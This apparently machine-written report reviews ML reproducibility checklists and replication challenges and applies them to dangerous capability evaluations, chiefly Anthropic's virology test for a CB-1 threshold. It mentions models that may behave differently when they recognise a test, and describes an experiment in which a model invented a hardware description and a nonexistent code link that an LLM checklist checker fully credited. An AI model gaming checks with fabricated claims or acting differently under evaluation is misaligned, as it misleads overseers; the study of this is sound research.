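# Lessons from machine learning reproducibility checklists and replication challenges for dangerous capability evaluations

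## What it means to reproduce a result, and what a dangerous capability evaluation claims

Reproducibility, in machine learning, means that someone else can run a published experiment again and get the same result. Most findings in the field come from computer experiments in which researchers train a program, called a model, on data, then test it and report a score. Researchers have often failed to repeat each other's work, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. This is despite the fact that such experiments should be easier to repeat than work in biology or sociology, because people built the whole apparatus. The paper also cites a 2016 *Nature* survey of researchers in many sciences, in which more than 70% had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment and over half had failed to reproduce one of their own.

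Machine learning conferences began to address reproducibility around 2018. That year, students on graduate courses tried to reproduce papers submitted to ICLR, a main machine learning conference. In 2019 NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, introduced a programme with a code submission policy, a public reproducibility challenge and a checklist for authors.

A dangerous capability evaluation is also an experiment on a model, testing whether it could carry out, or seriously help with, severe harm such as a biological or cyber attack. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests on their most capable models and publish the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card) released with the model. They cite the results when they explain which safeguards a model needs. Many of these models are closed, which means the company keeps the weights (the numbers that make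 up the trained model) and outsiders can use the model only through the company's service. Whether the lessons of ordinary reproduction apply to these tests depends first on what counts as repeating an experiment, and then on what developers claim based on the result.

### Four ways to repeat an experiment

In their report on the NeurIPS programme, Pineau and colleagues classify repeat experiments by whether they use the same data and whether they use the same analysis. "Analysis" includes the code and, strictly speaking, the computer that runs it.

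| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Reproducible | Robust |
| Different data | Replicable | Generalisable |

Suppose a team writes a program that identifies complaints among a bank's emails. The team tests it on 1,000 emails not used in training and reports that it labels 91% of them correctly, against 87% for an older method. If a second team runs the same code on the same emails and also gets 91%, the result is reproducible. If the second team runs the original code on 1,000 new emails from the same bank and finds that the program still beats the older method, the result is replicable. If the second team instead writes its own program from the description in the paper and runs it on the original emails, it tests whether the result is robust. If it runs its own program on a telephone company's emails, it tests whether the result is generalisable.

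Each kind of failure suggests a different problem. When the same code gives 84% on the same emails, the record of the experiment is probably incomplete or wrong. It may omit a setting, for example, or include the wrong version of the code. When the original code does badly on new emails, the first thousand may have been unusual. When a newly written program does worse on the old emails, the original code may contain something that the paper leaves out, possibly a bug. Pineau and colleagues make the related point that a second team running shared code will reproduce any faults in it. Reproduction is thus a fairly weak test of whether a finding is true, but it is a sensible place to start because it usually takes the least effort.

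How close a reproduced result must come to the original is partly a matter of convention. The website secartifacts, which has instructions for people who check the code and data behind computer security papers, gives a rule of thumb of within 5% of the reported value. Requiring exact agreement would be unreasonable because the same arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. Pineau and colleagues assume that a change of computer is small enough to ignore.

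Other bodies define these words differently, and some have reversed them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match usage outside computing, but left the old badges unchanged. A "replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means roughly what a "reproduced" badge means now, that an independent group got the result using the authors' own materials. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of competing definitions, includes one that reads "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", which is close to the reverse of the NeurIPS grid. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommends a single pair of definitions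 for all of science. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which fits the grid fairly well.

The hardest case to classify is a program that someone rewrites from scratch. In the grid, running it on the original data is a test of robustness. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, count it as replicability, defined as a different team getting congruent results with different code, different data or both. That definition covers three of the grid's four cells. They reviewed 101 papers that described themselves as being about reproducibility or one of its near-synonyms, and found eight topics. The largest, at about a fifth of the papers, was how to decide which of two models is better, which has little to do with repeating an experiment.

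Because usage varies so much, this report defines its terms as follows. Reproducing or rerunning an experiment means repeating it with the same materials and method and comparing the outcome with the reported one. Replicating means testing the same claim with new data or a newly built test. Reimplementing means writing the code again from the paper's description, without the original code. Artefacts are the materials a rerun needs besides the text (code, data, prompts, model weights, grading rules).

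### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic uses the VCT as evidence about whether the model crosses CB-1, a threshold in its safety policy. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

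The evaluation starts with a checkpoint, one saved version of the model. Developers save many during training, and the one they test may differ from the one the public later uses. In its summary of findings, Anthropic states that all the evaluations ran on the final checkpoint of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it writes that it used several checkpoints, and that several scores on the automated CB-1 tests, which include the VCT, came from an earlier version. The passage that gives the VCT score does not include which checkpoint produced it. To repeat the test, an outsider would need to know which checkpoint that was and have access to it.

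The earlier version was "helpful-only", meaning that Anthropic had removed the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Its reason was that refusals lower scores on these tests, so a model may look less capable than it is. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other biology tests, yet score higher than a newer model on the questions they do answer. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 35% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the tester drops them.

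Safeguards can also differ between products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different protections, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To rerun an evaluation, an outsider would therefore need the same safeguard settings and the rule for scoring refusals, as well as the model's name.

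The next element is elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) stress in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that the same model can score very differently depending on how testers elicit it. Newer models have settings for how much they reason before answering, and Anthropic had recently updated its version of the VCT to support them. A faithful rerun needs the exact prompts, those settings, any tools the model could use, the limit on answer length and the number of attempts.

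The outsider also needs the test questions and their images. The VCT has 322 questions, many of them with images, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Each presents a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and the designers chose knowledge that is hard to find through a web search. The outsider needs the software that presents the questions to the model as well, because it can change the score. Anthropic gives results for two older models under both its legacy version of the test and the updated one. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful differences in CB-1 capability, which looks reasonable for that purpose. But a rerun of Opus 5 that used the other version would miss the published number by more than the 5% rule of thumb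 allows.

A person or program must then mark the answers. Anthropic describes the VCT as a multiple-choice test, so marking relies mostly on an answer key, and an outsider would need that key and the rule for partly correct answers. Marking is harder when the output is a design or a plan. Another test in the same card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic warns that this test's automatic marking may reject some workable approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

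Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated VCT, averaged over all trials, and Anthropic plots the score with a 95% confidence interval. Anyone comparing a rerun with this score would want to know the number of trials and, ideally, the result on every question. If a model's true success rate on questions of this kind were 0.58, its score on a fresh draw of 322 independent questions would have a standard error of the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 / 322, or about 0.028. Scores from two properly run tests built in the same way could therefore easily differ by a few percentage points.

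Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it matches or beats the human expert average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that. The comparison depends on the humans as well as the model. SecureBio notes that experts in its tests often answer only a subset of the questions, so an outsider also needs to know who the experts were, which questions they answered and under what conditions.

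A notable score does not by itself show that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, which Anthropic defines in words. The company weighs the VCT together with its other evidence. On two long written virology tasks, where the mark for a notable result is 0.80, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the DNA test, it met all five criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, well below even the lower level of concern. Anthropic concludes from all the evidence that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold". It treats the model as though they do, and applies protections that include automatic filters on conversations and security controls against theft of the weights. To reproduce that conclusion, someone would need the rest of the evidence and some account of how Anthropic weighs a high score on one test against a low score on another.

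### The score and the verdict

The sentence "Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT" is a descriptive claim. The sentence about the CB-1 threshold is what Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call a normative claim in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. By their definition, a paper makes a normative claim if its abstract, conclusion or policy implications use its results to argue for a decision to deploy, that a threshold has been crossed or that a safeguard is adequate. Even "the model is below the threshold" is normative, because someone has had to decide how much capability is too much and what evidence is enough. OpenAI makes a typical claim of this kind in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a biology model, when it reports that its biological and chemical evaluations met its threshold for "High" capability and fell below the one for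 "Critical".

Suppose an outsider obtains every artefact in the VCT evaluation, reruns it and gets exactly 0.58. That result confirms the descriptive claim, but the normative claim still depends on several things that the rerun did not test.

One is relevance. The VCT measures answers to questions about laboratory problems, while CB-1 concerns what a person with modest training could actually make and deploy. Connecting the two requires an argument about what stops such people today, and the score doesn't show whether that argument is sound. Anthropic plans to stop using the DNA test because it is increasingly concerned that the results are weak evidence of whether the designs would work biologically. The result of one pathogen in ten could be reproducible and still be poor evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raised a similar question about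 Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had turned on stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out the risk.

A score also depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. It shows what a model did with particular prompts and tools, and better elicitation might bring out more. This matters much more for a claim that a model is under a threshold than for a claim that it may be over one, since a high score is already evidence of capability. If weak prompts held the score down, a rerun with the same prompts will give the same low score, and the match may be mistaken for confirmation.

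The threshold may also have no number. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes how much the decision depends on evaluations people ran by hand. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2 either, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. Thresholds can also change while scores stay the same. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

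Conversely, a failed reproduction damages a verdict only when the verdict depends on the part of the score that changed. If the outsider's rerun gave 0.45, the published score would be in serious doubt, but 0.45 is still about twice the expert average, so Anthropic's conclusion about CB-1 would probably stand.

### What ordinary reproduction relies on

A team that reruns another team's paper relies on five conditions. To judge whether a lesson from ordinary papers applies to a dangerous capability evaluation, we can ask which of these conditions the lesson depends on and whether they hold for the evaluation.

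1. The system is fixed and available. The second team can get hold of the same model, or train it again from the same recipe, and the model does not change between the two runs.

2. The authors can publish the materials. Confidential data and proprietary software were among the objections that Pineau and colleagues heard most often to the NeurIPS code policy.

3. Someone else can afford the rerun. Computing cost was another common objection, though Pineau and colleagues note that other people reproduced AlphaGo and BERT, two very large systems for their time, within months of their release.

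4. The system does not react to the test. The email program labels a message in the same way whether it comes from a customer or an examiner, whereas a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, might behave differently during one.

5. The author gains from a high score. Readers then know in which direction to suspect an error, and a sceptical rerun is mainly a search for a lower number.

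## The NeurIPS checklist and code policy

Apart from the public challenge, the 2019 NeurIPS programme asked authors to submit the code behind their experiments and complete a checklist about what the paper contained. Both requests were low-effort attempts to fix reproduction failures that occur when a second team lacks something the original team has. The causes that Pineau and colleagues list include training data that nobody else can get, vague descriptions of the training, missing code and unclear measures of success.

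A developer that reports a dangerous capability evaluation is in a similar position, since outsiders usually lack the checkpoint, the prompts and the grading rules. The NeurIPS experience gives some idea of how much a checklist and a voluntary code policy can achieve, though most NeurIPS authors had far less reason to withhold information.

### The two requests

The code policy applied to papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. NeurIPS expected researchers to release code for accepted papers by the deadline for final versions, 27 October 2019, but it did not enforce this or expect reviewers to judge a paper by its code. Researchers could submit a new implementation of their method instead of the code that had produced the published numbers. They could also submit code that would not run as supplied because it needed confidential data, unusual hardware or commercial software,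 as long as they explained what was missing. A second team might therefore be unable to repeat the exact experiment even if the paper complied with the policy.

The checklist began as a proposal at the 2018 conference and drew heavily on a form that *Nature* uses for life science papers. After a trial on the final versions of the 2018 papers, NeurIPS made version 1.2 compulsory in 2019. Authors filled it in when they submitted in May and again with the final version in October. They answered each item with yes, no or not applicable, and could add a comment. Reviewers could read the answers.

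Three of the 17 items covered models and algorithms: a clear description, an analysis of the time, memory and data the algorithm needs, and a link to the source code with a list of the other software it depends on. Three more covered theoretical claims and their proofs. The remaining 11 were about experimental results. They covered the source of the data, any exclusions, the split between training and testing data, and the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training) that the authors had tried. They also covered the number of runs, a definition of the measure used, error bars, an average with some indication of spread, and the computing equipment.

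Pineau and colleagues compare the form with the pre-flight checks that Boeing introduced in 1935 and with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has reduced deaths and complications. The comparison is limited because a pilot's checklist requires checking the aircraft itself, while the form requires an author to check only the text of the paper. An author can truthfully answer yes to a question about whether the paper includes error bars even if the error bars are wrong.

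### What authors and reviewers reported

Code did become more common. Pineau and colleagues give these figures for NeurIPS and for ICML, the second-largest conference in the field:

| Conference | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | no figure | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 40% | 74.4% |

The NeurIPS policy probably helped, but the table doesn't show how much. That year ICML also told authors that code availability would count in its decisions, and more researchers across the field were sharing code. The number of papers submitted to NeurIPS also rose by nearly 40% in a year, so the 2018 and 2019 authors were not the same population.

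Authors themselves reported the 40% figure at submission. At least one reviewer confirmed the presence of code for 71.5% of those papers, so more than a quarter of the statements went unconfirmed. Some of these were probably true, because a reviewer can easily miss a link or never look for one. But the presence of code is about the easiest thing on the form to check, and it takes much longer to establish that a paper specifies every hyperparameter. The organisers did not measure how accurate the other answers were, and they list this among the questions that need further study.

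Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they had looked at it in 2,255 and that it had helped with the review in 1,315. In 3,881 cases without code, they wished they had it. Papers with code at submission received higher scores, and the association was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸). This is weak evidence that the code caused the higher scores, since a team with time to tidy up its code may also have had time to do more careful work.

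Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the paper. The organisers note that although authors said for 87% of papers that they had clearly defined the measure or statistics they used, they said for 36% that error bars were not applicable. At least 23% of papers must have received both answers. Theory papers, which may have no experiments, explain only part of this, because just 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. At least 27% of submissions therefore had another main subject and were still marked as having no applicable error bars. A yes/no form can reveal this habit, but on its own it gives authors little reason to change it.

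Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence that the code policy, the checklist or the challenge had improved the quality of papers. The encouraging signs they mention are mostly about participation. Authors kept submitting papers and shared more code, and thousands of reviewers looked at code or wanted to. Finding out whether the papers were sounder would have required comparing papers written with the checklist to similar papers written without it.

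### Four objections to sharing code

The organisers heard the same objections to the code policy many times, and their replies vary in strength.

Some datasets are confidential, particularly in medicine and finance. Pineau and colleagues suggest that papers using such data also include results on a public dataset, so that others can at least check the method there. This works when the claim is about a method, but less well when it is about results on the confidential data. For example, if a developer reported a model's scores on a public biology test and a secret one, an outsider who confirmed the public score would still know little about the secret one.

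Companies also worried about proprietary software. The organisers could point out that although authors from industry often left code out of their first submission, most reported having supplied it by the final version. Industry papers also had a higher acceptance rate than those from universities. The policy made supplying code easier by exempting commercial libraries that did not contain the new algorithm. In a dangerous capability evaluation of a closed model, the model itself is proprietary, so the same exemption would let the developer withhold what an outsider needs to replicate the evaluation.

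Pineau and colleagues respond to concerns about computing cost by saying that other people reproduced AlphaGo and BERT within months. Their only reference for this is ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. It shows that a well-equipped group could rebuild such a system, but most reviewers could not. Pineau and colleagues concede that some experiments are impractical for nearly everyone else to repeat.

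The remaining objection was that sharing code spreads the mistakes in it. Pineau and colleagues accept this and agree that reimplementing a method from its description has real value. They answer that having the code makes both checking and reimplementing much easier, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. This seems right, and it applies to evaluations too. An outsider who has a test's grading program can look for workable answers that it rejects, even without access to the model.

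### The checklist for language research

Natural language processing (NLP) conferences introduced a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, but they did not have to include any of the information in the paper itself. Reviewers saw the answers, which were not made public. Across all items, 62.7% of the answers were yes.

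Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of yes answers and found that this number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rate between groups (r² = 0.53), though less within any single conference. But the 664 papers (about 6%) with yes answers to every question had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below their conference's average.

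Magnusson and colleagues favour the explanation that some authors ticked yes for every item because it was the quickest way to complete a compulsory form. At one conference that allowed blanks, 89 papers had entirely empty forms, and their acceptance rate was 24.1 points below average. The item on new data may also have contributed. It asks whether the paper describes how the authors collected new data, and authors who collected none should answer "not applicable". Authors who truthfully answer yes to every item must therefore have collected new data, and papers with new data had an acceptance rate about five points lower than the rest. Either way, reviewers do not seem to have rewarded yes answers alone, and Magnusson and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that reviewers were judging the papers.

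The link between yes answers and acceptance did not hold everywhere. Magnusson and colleagues compared their results with those from NeurIPS 2019 and found that, for all but one of the NeurIPS items on experimental results, papers answering yes had a below-average acceptance rate. The link may reflect what each field's reviewers like more than the value of complete reporting.

Self-reporting also affects the figures on code. Authors said they had supplied a link to code for 45.9% of the NLP papers. At NeurIPS, authors claimed code for 38.8% of papers, and reviewers confirmed it for 27.7%. Magnusson and colleagues applied that shortfall to the NLP papers and estimated that the true figure might be about a third. One source of the discrepancy, according to comments on the forms, is that some authors answered yes when they only planned to release code later.

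Reviewers rated papers with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any checklist item. These ratings were impressions and were not based on running anything. Acceptance rates were nearly the same with and without code. Of the papers with new data, nearly one in 11 neither shared the data nor described how it was collected, and 28.9% of those were still accepted, compared with 39.4% of all papers in the study.

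To see whether the checklist improved reporting, Magnusson and colleagues compared their data with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of the ten comparable items were more common afterwards. But the later data came from authors' own answers rather than a hand check, which favours the later papers. The rates barely changed over the year that the four conferences span. They recommend publishing the completed checklists, so that readers can hold authors to their answers, and letting authors submit code privately when they cannot release it. Private submission is the more useful idea for closed models, because it allows code to be checked without being published.

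### Trials of checklists

Such comparisons cannot separate a checklist's effect from the habits of authors who fill it in carefully. A randomised trial can, and the best one comes from animal research. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist at PLOS ONE, a large scientific journal. The ARRIVE guidelines set out what a paper about live animals should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals and whether they assigned treatments at random.

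The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts that the journal received between March and June 2015. Half went through the normal process. For the other half, the journal emailed the authors that they must complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page on which the manuscript dealt with each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors scored each accepted manuscript against a detailed version of the guidelines without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third settled disagreements.

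No manuscript in either group met every requirement. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one of the 38 items improved by a statistically significant amount. The share of manuscripts that described the animals' living conditions, such as food, water and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. This information is useful, but it is among the easiest to add after the work is finished. The share that reported whether the people assessing the results knew which animals had received the treatment hardly changed, from 18.8% to 19.2%. The median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

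The trial could have missed modest effects, because Hair and colleagues designed it to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item. Some smaller differences did favor the checklist, such as the share of manuscripts explaining the number of animals, which went from 3.5% to 7.5%. Still, the result is a serious warning against expecting much from a form alone, because the procedure closely resembles the one at NeurIPS. Authors filled in the checklist, and nobody at the journal compared their answers with the manuscript.

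That missing comparison may be the main reason for the poor result. Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review improved them. They also cite a study of ten *Nature* journals, which made a different checklist compulsory at the first revision and then saw better reporting than similar journals did. The *Nature* study was not randomised, and the researchers whose papers it covered were already revising them with a fair hope of publication. Even trained assessors can find checking difficult. Those at PLOS ONE agreed well on simple questions, such as whether the title named the species, but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. Hair and colleagues suggest shorter checklists, limited to the items that matter most.

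Language models could check more papers than human editors can. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tried this with volunteers before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. For each checklist question, their assistant sent the paper, the question and the author's answer to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the answer matched the paper. Only the authors saw the feedback. In each of 234 submissions, the assistant found something to improve on 8 to 13 of the 15 questions.

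About 70% of the authors who answered a survey afterwards found the feedback useful, and a similar share planned to change something. With 63 survey participants and no control group, the trial can't show that the papers improved. The planned changes were often to the checklist answers. Of 35 survey responses that described changes, 14 mentioned explaining those answers more fully and six mentioned adding detail about the experiments, data or computing. The most frequent complaint was that the assistant was inaccurate. It sometimes asked for things that were already in the paper, and it once treated a thought experiment as a real experiment.

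Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could cheat. They had another model use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the explanations on the form, while leaving the paper unchanged. After three rounds, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model invented a description of the hardware and a web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant gave both full marks. The assistant did not open links or run code. A current model would probably misread fewer papers than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but with the same restrictions it would still have to rely on the author's claims for much of what it checked.

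### The current form and closed models

NeurIPS has since included the reproducibility items in a broader checklist that also covers ethics and social impact. NeurIPS (2021) took some of the wording directly from the earlier form, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main NLP conferences, largely based its own checklist on the NeurIPS one. The NeurIPS requirements have become stricter. NeurIPS (2022) still treated a written explanation of each answer as optional, but the NeurIPS (2026) paper template tells authors to write one or two sentences after every answer, including "not applicable". Papers without the checklist face rejection before review. Reviewers and the people who supervise them see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper.

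Answering a checklist question matters more than what the answer is. Under the template, "no" is perfectly acceptable with a proper justification, for example that error bars would have taken too much computing time. In a copy of NeurIPS's separate guidelines dated April 2026, "no because the code is proprietary" is acceptable. The code policy is also mild. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code and asks for an explanation if it will not run by itself. Under the template's rules, reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. The form is ambiguous, since "N/A" can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Someone planning a rerun needs to know which is meant, and can find out only from the written explanation.

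The clause most relevant to frontier models is under the question on reproducibility. Every submission must offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results, though not necessarily code. For a new model, this can mean access through a hosted service, so neither the weights nor the training data need to be public. The template says that access to closed models may be limited, for instance to registered users, but that other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

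*FIKA-BENCH*, a benchmark for recognising unfamiliar objects in photographs, shows how much a published experiment can depend on closed services. Li and Peng (2026) tested several closed models, including GPT-5-mini, which got 17.4% of the 311 questions right, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which got 20.6%. They also used closed models to select hard questions. They ran GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash on candidate images and kept only the images that the models got wrong in categories where accuracy was below 40%. Anyone with an account could try the published questions on the same services while those services last, but building a new set of questions in the same way would require the two filtering models as they were at the time.

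The clause does not say how long the path must remain available, whether it must lead to the same version of the model, or who counts as another researcher. These gaps matter for dangerous capability evaluations because an ordinary account gives access to the released model with its safeguards on, while the developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint with the safeguards removed. But the word "verifying" leaves room for arrangements other than a public rerun. A developer could have a few outside testers sign a confidentiality agreement and give them access to the checkpoint it tested. That would arguably satisfy the clause, even though most readers could not repeat the test.

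### Disclosure and correctness

The case for checklists is strongest on disclosure. Authors shared more code after NeurIPS asked for it, and NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the paper, so readers can see what is missing and why. The result at PLOS ONE suggests that even this gain depends on somebody checking the answers. NeurIPS can also refuse to review a paper submitted without the checklist, whereas developers publish their own model reports without needing a conference to accept them. Vishwarupe and colleagues have proposed extending the NeurIPS checklist to safety claims, but this would cover only the work that developers choose to submit.

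There is no comparable evidence that checklists make results more likely to be correct. The PLOS ONE trial measured what authors wrote about their experiments, and the NLP study relied on authors' own reports of what they had written. To show an effect on correctness, researchers would have to rerun experiments from papers written with and without a checklist and count how many results held up in each group. None of these studies did this. A large effect would be surprising, since an author whose code contains an unnoticed bug can answer every checklist question truthfully.

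Asking which checkpoint produced each score in a model report would expose gaps like the one in Anthropic's account of the virology test. It would be much less useful to ask whether the testers had brought out the model's full ability, because testers who used weak prompts would have no particular reason to doubt a low score and would answer yes.

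## The ML Reproducibility Challenge and the coding agents that reran ICML 2026

A completed checklist doesn't show whether a result is correct. Someone has to rerun the experiment to find out, and researchers get little credit for that. The ML Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which was part of the 2019 NeurIPS programme, recruits volunteers, many of them students, to rerun experiments. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held a much larger event in which volunteers gave this work to coding agents, language models that write and run programs with little supervision. Comparing the two helps separate obstacles caused by a shortage of labour from those caused by missing materials.

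### How volunteers reproduced papers

The first edition, in 2018, was mostly coursework. Pineau and colleagues explain that the organisers chose ICLR partly because its calendar suited final projects in graduate courses. ICLR also put submissions online during review, so students could read them and write to the authors. The NeurIPS 2019 edition covered accepted papers instead. It opened on 31 October, just after the deadline for final versions, so that participants could use any code the authors had released.

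A team claimed a paper, tried to reproduce its results, and could discuss problems with the authors on the public website OpenReview. The team then submitted a report. NeurIPS reviewers read the reports and selected a small number for *ReScience C*, a journal that publishes reproductions.

| Edition | Papers claimed | Institutions | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | 31 | no figure |
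| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers in 2019, so volunteers claimed roughly 12% of them, and about 6% ended up with a reviewed report. Some teams may have dropped out because the term ended, and others because they could not get the method to work. A count of finished reports would leave out both groups.

Each report took a lot of work. Yildiz (2020) describes a university course with the same format, in which groups of two to four students spent eight weeks on a paper at about 13 hours a week each, or about 200 to 400 hours per paper. Students could post their findings publicly on ReproducedPapers.org or keep them private.

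Some readers wanted the challenge to produce a "reproducibility score". Pineau and colleagues declined because most reports' findings did not fit such a coarse summary. A paper usually makes several claims, and a team may confirm one, fail to confirm another and be unable to test the rest. A score would also hide whether the paper or the replication was at fault. If a student's program gives a lower number than the paper reports, the mistake may be in the student's program.

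### From coursework to a conference track

Later changes to the challenge were largely attempts to reward participants better. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers' announcement of this year's edition, reproductions do badly under the field's usual standard of novelty because they introduce no new method and set no records. In 2023 the challenge moved from *ReScience* to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal in the field. Participants presented posters at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, and the challenge held its own conference at Princeton in 2025. In 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track.

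NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets out the current procedure. TMLR must first accept a paper, and the MLRC committee then mainly checks that it fits the track. Successful and failed reproductions are equally welcome.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December. Four of them cover just two original papers, each reproduced separately by two teams. The challenge now publishes fewer and more thorough studies than it did in 2019, when it reviewed 84 reports. Each study is probably more useful to people who rely on the original paper, but the challenge is now further from being a survey of the field.

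### One report in detail

*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025), one of the papers that two teams reproduced, proposed a method to stop a language model from recommending different films to similar people because of their gender, age or occupation. Its abstract reports that the method reduced fairness violations by up to 95.5% while keeping recommendations accurate.

FACTER gives each recommendation a score, S. The score goes up if the recommendation is far from what the user chose next. It also goes up if the model recommends something very different to people with similar viewing histories but different demographics. FACTER then sets a threshold, Q, so that 90% of an initial batch of scores fall below it. Any later recommendation that scores above Q counts as a violation.

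A violation has two effects. FACTER stores it, and once the same pattern has appeared three times (romance films recommended to women, for example), it adds an instruction to the prompt to avoid that pattern. It also updates the threshold:

new Q = 0.95 × old Q + 0.05 × S

By definition, S is greater than Q in a violation, so the new threshold is always higher than the old one. If Q is 1.2 and S is 1.8, the threshold rises to 1.23. The number of violations can therefore fall even if the recommendations get no fairer.

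In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) tested four claims about the FACTER method: that it reduces violations, loses little accuracy, works on two datasets and works with different language models. The team, four students and a colleague at the University of Amsterdam, rewrote the program from scratch. They resolved unclear details by checking the published code and writing to the original authors.

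The paper and the code differed in several places. The paper's text and one figure suggested that the threshold falls over time, one equation kept it constant, and the code used the update rule above. The paper also defined one of its fairness measures using the model's internal weights, but the code compared the recommendations themselves.

The most important discrepancy was probably over what counted as a correct recommendation. The paper's wording and the code both implied that each user had one correct film, but the paper reported a recall of 0.389 and an NDCG of 0.445. Recall is the share of correct films that appear in the list of ten, and NDCG is a similar measure that gives more credit for correct films near the top. With one correct film per user, average NDCG cannot be higher than average recall, because recall is 1 if the film appears anywhere in the list, while NDCG is 1 only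 if the film comes first. The original authors confirmed that having several correct films per user was consistent with their study, but the exact rule for choosing them remained unclear. The students used the next ten films that each user had reviewed.

These are the results on the MovieLens dataset with Llama 3-8B, a small open model:

| Measure | Reported | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, ordinary prompt | 0.458 | 0.035 |
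| NDCG, FACTER | 0.445 | 0.029 |
| Violations, ordinary prompt | 112 | 42.7 |
| Violations, FACTER | 5 | 9.0 with the moving threshold, 35.3 with the initial one |

The 95.5% reduction reported in the abstract is the fall from 112 violations to 5. In the reproduction, most of the improvement disappeared when the students counted violations against the initial threshold. On the second dataset, Amazon film reviews, the count fell from 107.7 with an ordinary prompt to 3.0 with the moving threshold, but rose to 110.7 with the initial one. Among violations, the part of the score that measures unequal treatment also rose from 0.872 to 1.283 over three passes through the data.

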